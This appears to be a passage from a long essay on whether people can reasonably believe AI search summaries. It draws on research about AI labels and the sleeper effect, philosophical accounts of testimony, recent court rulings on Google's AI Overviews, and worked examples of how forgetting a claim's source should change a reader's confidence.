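Doubt prompted by a headline's style can also fade. According to PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, people were less inclined to believe headlines with a sensational opening when they first read them. Two weeks later their belief had rebounded, even when they had read a full article beneath the headline. The sensational words came first, so the order that Kumkale and Albarracín identified may not be essential for every kind of doubt.

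When people learn about a source may matter because of how they build up their understanding of a story. *The continued influence effect and situation models* argues that people who learn early that an informant is unreliable build this into their picture of what happened, while people who learn it late have two separate memories, and the link between them decays. On that view, a summary that began "According to a pharmacy chain" would protect a reader for longer than one with an icon after the sentence.

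Naming a source early might make readers discount a doubtful claim less at first, though for longer. In Kumkale and Albarracín's data, doubtful messages were more persuasive at the start (0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.11) when the reason for doubt came first or readers had little ability or motivation to think about the message. These figures come from different experiments, so the idea is only a lead for designers to test.

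### An AI label, a month later

No published experiment appears to have shown people claims with an AI label and measured their belief in those claims again days or weeks later. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, a systematic review of journalism research, found only ten studies of disclosure, few of which isolated the effect of the label. Zindulka and colleagues tested people about six days later, but they measured memory for people's own work with a chatbot, not belief.

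The studies of first impressions suggest that there is often little doubt to lose:

- An "AI-generated" label lowered the rated accuracy of headlines by 2.66 percentage points in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, compared with 9.33 points for a label saying that the headline was false.
- In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages were about equally persuasive with an AI label, a human expert's name or no label.
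- *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a misleading text on economics influenced people whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.
- Labels on AI-generated images had a larger effect, lowering belief in a post's main claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations in *Labeling AI-generated media online*.

For comparison, the usual effect of a source's credibility right after reading is 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*.

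If the AI label on headlines lost influence as fast as the labels in the advertisement experiments, its 2.66-point effect would shrink to between half a point and one point within ten minutes. This is a rough guess, because the studies used different materials and scales, but it suggests that an AI label's initial effect is too small for its loss to matter much for most claims. A strong warning on a dangerous health claim would have a larger initial effect, so it would be a better candidate for a true sleeper effect.

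Many readers never form the doubt. In the study by König and colleagues, only 35% of the people whose text came with the ChatGPT note could say afterward that ChatGPT or an AI had written it. The note had not lowered belief among the rest, so their belief would not need to rise later. The near-zero memory for AI sites in the experiment by Metzger and colleagues is consistent with this.

The same reasoning applies when the cited page is a weak source, such as a stranger's Facebook post. A reader who sees the name and doubts the claim will probably lose some of that doubt, while one who never looks at the link will judge the claim from the start by how plausible it sounds. Albarracín et al. (2017) also describe a sleeper effect in which weak arguments from credible sources gain influence over time, so a reader might remember that a health service backed a claim but forget how little the page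 said to support it.

Forgetting also removes the advantage of good sources, and the older evidence is most consistent on this point. In Hovland and Weiss's study, trusted sources lost almost half of their initial effect in a month, and the testing foundation lost much of its advantage in ten minutes. If AI summaries work the same way, a claim from a large clinical trial and an equally plausible one from a Facebook post should end up about equally believable to someone who has forgotten their sources.

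## Is it reasonable to believe a summary whose sources one never saw or has forgotten?

The reader with bleeding gums believes that green tea helps, but she can't say who found that out, and she may never have known. On most philosophical accounts, she could reasonably believe a summary about a simple fact, such as the year a bridge opened, without looking at its sources. Believing health advice this way is harder to defend. Whether her belief is reasonable depends on how good her grounds were when she read the summary and on how forgetting the source affected them.

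### Taking someone's word

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything people learn from what others say or write, including textbooks and bus timetables. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Most philosophers agree that people get much of their knowledge this way, but they disagree about when a hearer is entitled to that knowledge.

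Reductionists, who trace their view to Hume, think a hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony themselves. Believing a friend then reduces to ordinary inference: he said he got a puppy, he has usually been right about such things, so he probably got one.

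Reductionists disagree about what a hearer's reasons for believing testimony must cover. Global reductionists require reasons to think that people in general tend to tell the truth. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that a hearer could never gather such reasons, because checking one person's word would mean relying on another's, which would also need checking, and nobody has time to confirm history, medicine and biology in person. Elizabeth Fricker objected that testimony is too varied to have one level of reliability, since your friends are probably reliable about which music they like and less so about politics. Local reductionists require reasons to trust the particular speaker on the particular subject and occasion.

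Anti-reductionists hold instead that a hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason to doubt it. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, argued that humans naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. Modern defenders include Coady and Tyler Burge. Burge argues that a message that makes sense is a sign that a rational being produced it, and that rational beings are, other things being equal, sources of truth. Anti-reductionism easily explains how a three-year-old can learn from her parents without having checked their record.

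Jennifer Lackey rejects both views. Against reductionism, she and others describe a traveler who asks a stranger the way to her hotel. It seems fine for her to believe him, even though she knows almost nothing about him or about how honest people in that country are. Against anti-reductionism, Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, seemingly in English, in which they report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but believing it would be irrational because she doesn't know what aliens use notebooks for.

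Lackey's own view is that the speaker must actually be reliable and the hearer must have some reasons of her own. Those reasons only need to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker, since they don't have to justify the belief by themselves.

### The reader who stops at the summary

Our reader has a long record with Google on matters she could check, such as opening hours and bus routes, but none on gum disease. Even if she tried the tea and her gums improved, she wouldn't know whether they would have improved without it. On Fricker's local test, Google's accuracy about opening hours gives her little reason to trust it on medicine. The audits support that caution, since summaries seem less reliable on health questions.

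She could point to the audits. But she would have read about them in a newspaper, and a strict reductionist would want to know what she has seen for herself that makes the newspaper trustworthy. Hardly anyone could answer that question for most of their beliefs. Strict reductionism is a poor guide to summaries in particular because it implies that nearly every belief about medicine is unreasonable, whether it came from a summary or a textbook.

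Anti-reductionism makes it much easier to count her belief as reasonable, perhaps too easy. She has no specific reason to doubt the tea claim, and Google's advice to check important information applies equally to every answer. But the arguments for trusting people by default don't obviously extend to software. Nature did not give language models a disposition to tell the truth. Burge's argument has readers infer a rational author from an intelligible sentence, which they can no longer do. Reid's third disposition, the sense of when to be wary, seems to fail too, since people in Bink and colleagues' experiment rated wrong answer boxes as more credible than right ones.

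Some anti-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, add that the hearer must stay alert for signs of error. Many of those signs are in the linked sources, where someone who reads only the AI summary won't see them. Critics of anti-reductionism often ask whether one may believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, and most readers would hesitate to. If Google's model restates the blogger's advice in its usual even prose, the reader no longer sees a reason to hesitate, even though the advice is no more reliable.

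Lackey's account fits the case best because it locates the problem in the source, where the audits found it. When AI summaries were new, readers were a little like the person with the aliens' notebook, because they had fluent English from a source whose habits they didn't know. After two years of mostly right answers, relying on a summary is no longer irrational, so our reader meets the hearer's condition. Whether the source meets the other condition depends on the question. It probably does for the year a bridge opened, but the health audit gives good reason to think it doesn't for treating bleeding gums.

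This means that two people can read their summaries with equal care, one about bridges and one about gum health, and only the first ends up with a justified belief. Neither can tell from the page whether her own belief is justified. A strict reductionist would call that unfair to the second reader, but careful reading doesn't make a source reliable. A reader who knows that health answers are less reliable can at least lower her confidence in all of them.

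### Is anyone speaking?

All these accounts assume that a claim comes from a speaker who is responsible for it. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, reports that most philosophers require a speaker to intend to tell people something, to be answerable for whether it is true, and to be the kind of being people can trust and feel betrayed by. By these criteria, a language model is not a speaker. If the summary isn't testimony, our reader needs some other ground for believing it.

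She might treat it like a reading on an instrument. Drivers believe a fuel gauge because the amount of fuel moves the needle, and because the gauge has matched the tank before. Ernest Sosa argues that people earn the right to rely on instruments by induction from repeated use. Freiman thinks the comparison fails, because accounts of instruments examine the device and the observer's eyesight and ignore the content of sentences. A practical difference is that a gauge responds directly to the one thing it measures, while the model's text about gums depends on web pages, which may or may not depend on the state of anyone's gums.

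In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) go further, using an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom. A trained parrot squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. But the parrot hasn't committed itself to anything. It doesn't accept that the thing is colored or deny that it is green, and nobody can hold it accountable if it is wrong. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawk, and give no reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for them.

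A person can vouch for a machine without understanding its inner workings. Having watched it perform reliably over time may be enough, if others have reason to respect that person's judgment. Google told a reporter that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews responses are accurate, but that assurance is about responses in general, and no one vouches for the specific sentence about green tea. When our reader passes on the tip, she vouches for it herself, though she may not realize it. If her friend asks how she knows, "Google says so" is an excuse and not a justification, on Sparrow and Flenady's account.

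Their argument is convincing about responsibility but less so about belief. They concede that people can infer facts from reliable machines, and someone who wants to know what year a bridge opened needs only an answer that is very likely right. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) has a similar weakness. It argues that people care mostly about the mind behind the words, which AI text lacks. That is true of a love letter, but someone looking up a home remedy mainly wants one that works.

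### Can a machine make a claim?

A related dispute concerns whether models assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only on raw text fails the first requirement. A model that its developers have also tuned for correctness, or for sticking to its sources, may meet the first but fails the second. AI Overviews seem to belong to this second group.

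Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, take the most extreme position. They argue that words have literal meaning only if the right intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, our reader didn't misread the sentence about tea, because it had no literal meaning. But she still formed a belief that is true or false, so we can still ask whether she should have formed it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, place chatbots in an intermediate category, "proto-assertors", drawing on how the ability to assert develops.

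Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, offers a more usable proposal. He defines "AI-testimony" as output that expresses a proposition, is generated by an AI without direct human involvement, and feels to the recipient much like something a person told them. He assigns responsibility for its truth to the many people and companies behind the system but leaves open how they should divide it.

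These conditions separate the answer boxes that Google puts above its results from the AI summaries it puts there. If your phone reads out a text message from your brother, that is your brother's testimony, however complicated the electronics. An answer box is also a person's testimony, since a person wrote its words for readers. In an AI summary, no person composed the sentence or decided to send it. Freiman's third condition is less helpful. Reading a summary on a results page feels less like a conversation than using a chatbot does, so the summary would count as AI-testimony to a lesser degree, although the same claim would be no less reliable there.

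### A digest of what other people wrote

A summary may be most naturally described as a condensed version of other people's testimony. On this view, our reader is relying on the pharmacy's staff writer and on Ana Ramalho, the periodontist who ran the trial, and the model only relays their claims. In a 2025 talk, *The epistemological consequences of llms*, an information researcher described language models as transmitters of knowledge that people have already justified, and worried that people will treat the models as the justification itself.

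Freiman considers the idea that a chatbot delivers the collective testimony of everyone whose writing went into its training. He rejects it because those people never intended to tell the chatbot's users anything. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that models inherit the products of testimony without the standing of someone who testifies. It also predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of what people write more consistently than information about who wrote it or what would count against it.

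This objection applies only partly to search summaries, because they draw on pages that the software has just fetched and that people published for readers like ours. But a summary passes on what those people said only if it reports the pages accurately. Xu and colleagues found no proper support in the cited pages for 11% of claims, so those sentences had no testimony to pass on. A reader who doesn't open the links can't tell which sentences they are.

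Lackey describes a creationist teacher who reads reliable textbooks and tells her fourth-grade class that modern humans evolved from an earlier species, *Homo erectus*. The teacher doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, but her students seem to learn it from her anyway. If they do, a model's lack of beliefs doesn't by itself prevent people from gaining knowledge through it. The example depends on the teacher sticking to the textbooks, though, and it wouldn't support the same conclusion if she made up one sentence in nine.

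In May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted an injunction over Google's AI Overviews, which had tied two publishers to scams and subscription traps. None of the linked pages had made that connection, as Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the results themselves. Its judgment, LG München I (2026), treats the summaries as Google's own content, not as search results. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court also found that Google could have compared the text with its sources without contacting anyone, and had not done so even after the publishers complained.

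That last finding bears on Sparrow and Flenady's worry that society may end up blaming people for claims they had no means of checking, since Google did have the means. The ruling may not last. Google has said it will appeal, and the law firm SKW Schwarz notes that another German decision on AI output took a different approach. In the United States, Google failed in July 2026 to escape a defamation suit over false AI statements about the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

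If these rulings hold, Google will be held accountable when a summary defames a company. The rulings do much less for our reader, because nobody has defamed her and no publisher will sue over an exaggerated benefit of green tea. The legal pressure will make Google more careful about companies' reputations, but it may not change the medical advice.

Whether a summary counts as testimony matters little to whether a reader can reasonably believe it. Some philosophers think that a speaker who tells you something gives you an assurance, and that the assurance itself justifies your belief. Lackey replies with the case of Evelyn, who overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. Your friend has assured you and not her, but if she knows as much about your friend as you do, she seems just as entitled to believe it. Our reader can be in Evelyn's position with respect to the pharmacy's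 writer. She needs a chain of reliable steps from the trial to her screen.

### Sally and the broccoli

So far our reader has had the summary in front of her, but a month later she has only the belief. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1999 paper "Internalism Exposed" describes someone in that position. Sally learned from a New York Times science article that broccoli is healthy, and she sensibly believed it. A year later she still believes it, but she has forgotten where she read it and has no other evidence. Most people would call her belief reasonable. If it isn't, very few of anyone's beliefs about history or medicine are reasonable either.

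Now suppose a second Sally read the same thing in a supermarket tabloid and also forgot the source. Both women are now equally confident that broccoli is good for them. Goldman thinks only the first has a justified belief, and the pair of cases is awkward for anyone who thinks justification depends on what is in a person's mind.

That position is internalism, and Barnett distinguishes two versions of it in *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence*. Synchronic internalism counts only a person's present mental states. Both Sallys remember the claim vividly and know that their memories are usually right, so on this version their beliefs are equally justified. A defender can accept that and add that the second Sally made her mistake a year ago, when she trusted the tabloid, and isn't making another one now. Diachronic internalism also counts past mental states, so on this version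 the two women's beliefs can differ in justification. But neither woman can find out by reflection which of the two she is.

Preservationists say that memory keeps a belief's original justification, even when the person has forgotten what it was. They often compare memory with testimony, saying that a person can remember only what she knew before, just as a speaker can pass on only what she knows. Like Goldman, preservationists conclude that the first Sally's belief remains justified and the second's never was. Lackey disputes the comparison, arguing that memory can produce new knowledge.

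Preservationism is hard to use as advice, because a person who has forgotten the source can't check what justification her memory has preserved. It also assumes that memory works like storage, although people often infer a claim's source and tend to believe a claim more after repetition. A person may end up more confident in a belief than its original grounds warranted, and memory has no justification to preserve for the extra confidence.

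Preservationism implies that a reader's belief in a summary's claim can be no better grounded a month later than it was when she closed the page. If she had only Google's name and a few icons she didn't look at to go on, forgetting the icons doesn't weaken her grounds. The problem was already there when she read the summary, and Lackey's two conditions describe it.

Gilbert Harman took a more relaxed view in his 1986 book *Change in View*. He argued that people don't keep track of their reasons, and that trying to would clutter their minds. They may therefore keep a belief until they come to think their reasons for it were no good. On this view, both Sallys may keep their beliefs about broccoli until then.

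Critics reply that this makes any belief justified merely because someone already holds it. AI summaries expose another weakness. Suppose the pharmacy chain announces that it is withdrawing its home-remedy articles because a staff writer invented some of the figures, and our reader sees the news. If she remembered where the green tea tip came from, Harman's rule would require her to drop it. Since she doesn't, the rule lets her keep it, although she has just learned a fact that ought to change her mind. The rule works only for people who can connect bad news about a source with the beliefs they got from it.

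### How sure should Sally be?

The synchronic view can still give both women useful advice if the question is how confident to be, instead of whether to believe. Suppose that four in five of the health claims Sally takes in come from sources that are right 90% of the time, and the rest come from sources that are right half the time. These figures are invented. If she has forgotten which kind a claim came from, and nothing about it gives her a clue, her best estimate is the average:

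0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

The Sally who read the Times should therefore become less sure, going from 90% to 82%. The Sally who read the tabloid should go up from 50% to 82%, even though she has learned nothing. That rise looks absurd, which makes Goldman's objection persuasive. Forgetting the source lost her useful information, but 82% is still the best estimate she can make from what she remembers, and it would be about right on average across a hundred people in her position.

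In the experiments on forgotten labels, readers made about half the adjustment that forgetting would justify. Claims from trusted sources lost much of their advantage, but claims from doubtful ones gained little. A reader who gets almost all her health claims from AI summaries can forget where a claim came from and still know it was probably a summary, so she can judge it by how often summaries are right about health. Someone who also reads a hospital's pages loses more by forgetting which claims came from where.

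### When two reports are really one

Forgetting sources also makes it hard to count evidence. Suppose our reader starts out thinking that the green tea claim is as likely to be true as false. She then reads a report of a kind that is four times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Her odds go from even to 4 to 1, or 80%. If she reads a second, independent report of the same kind, her odds multiply by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94%.

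If Google and a chatbot both drew on the pharmacy's article, the second report would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so she should still be 80% sure. A reader who doesn't know the sources can't tell whether she should be 80% or 94% sure.

She can still work out a sensible figure in between. Suppose a source of this kind has an 80% chance of reporting that tea helps if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Two independent sources will both report it 64% of the time if it is true and 4% of the time if it is false. Two reports from the same page will always agree, so the chances stay at 80% and 20%. If she thinks the reports are as likely to share a page as not, she can average the two cases to get 72% and 12%. Two matching reports are then six times as likely if the claim is true, so if she was undecided beforehand, she should now be about 86% sure.

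Few people would do the arithmetic to see that this is closer to 80% than to 94%. Two reports based on the same page always agree, so their agreement is some evidence that they are.

Remembering the publishers would not always help. If she reads the tip on the pharmacy's website and again in a newspaper, but both articles describe Ramalho's trial of sixty dental students, she has only one piece of evidence even if she remembers both publishers. To count her evidence correctly, she needs to know which study each article relied on. A summary with eight links may likewise rest on one study, and the underlying study is the part of a source that a summary is least likely to show.

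Sources that agree on a claim can also disagree about the facts behind it, and a summary can hide that disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two detectives who each report that exactly one person stole a restaurant's curry. One has excellent evidence that Steph acted alone, and the other has excellent evidence that Seth did. Someone who hears only "there was one thief" from both seems to have strong support for it. If she heard their reasons, she would know that at least one detective had accused the wrong person, and she might wonder whether there were two thieves. A summary that cited both detectives for "one thief" would be accurate but would omit the most useful information in their reports, that they accuse different people.

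### Is forgetting the source just good housekeeping?

There is a decent defense of forgetting sources. Someone who picks up twenty claims a day would have more than 7,000 sources to remember by the end of the year, and she would never need nearly all of them. If she believes only claims from good sources, she can forget which source each one came from, because she checked it before accepting the claim. Harman's point about clutter supports this, and so does preservationism, since a well-vetted belief would stay justified after its source was forgotten.

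The defense holds for people who check a source before believing it. A reader who opens a page can see who runs it and what it is selling, and can decide not to believe it. People who stop at the summary mostly skip that step, since they open a cited page only about once in 40 searches. A few may hover over the link and judge the publisher by its name. For the others, Google's software did any vetting when it ranked the pages and chose the links. How harmless their forgetting is depends on how good that vetting was, which is why the difference between bridges and gums matters here.

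Even when a reader checks a claim carefully, the check is only good enough for her purpose at the time. Our reader half believed the tip because cold tea was cheap and could hardly hurt her. If a friend with loose teeth asks her advice next year, the same claim needs a stricter check, because the friend might put off seeing a dentist. Her original check was too light for that, and she can't redo it because she doesn't remember the page.

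She can instead check the claim when it starts to matter, by searching again. This takes less effort than remembering thousands of sources and is the better policy for most purposes. But she has to suspect that the belief needs checking, and a confident memory gives her no reason to. If the new summary draws on the same pharmacy article, it will repeat her belief in different words, and by the arithmetic above she should be no surer than before. To learn anything new, she has to open the article and find out whether there was more than one trial.
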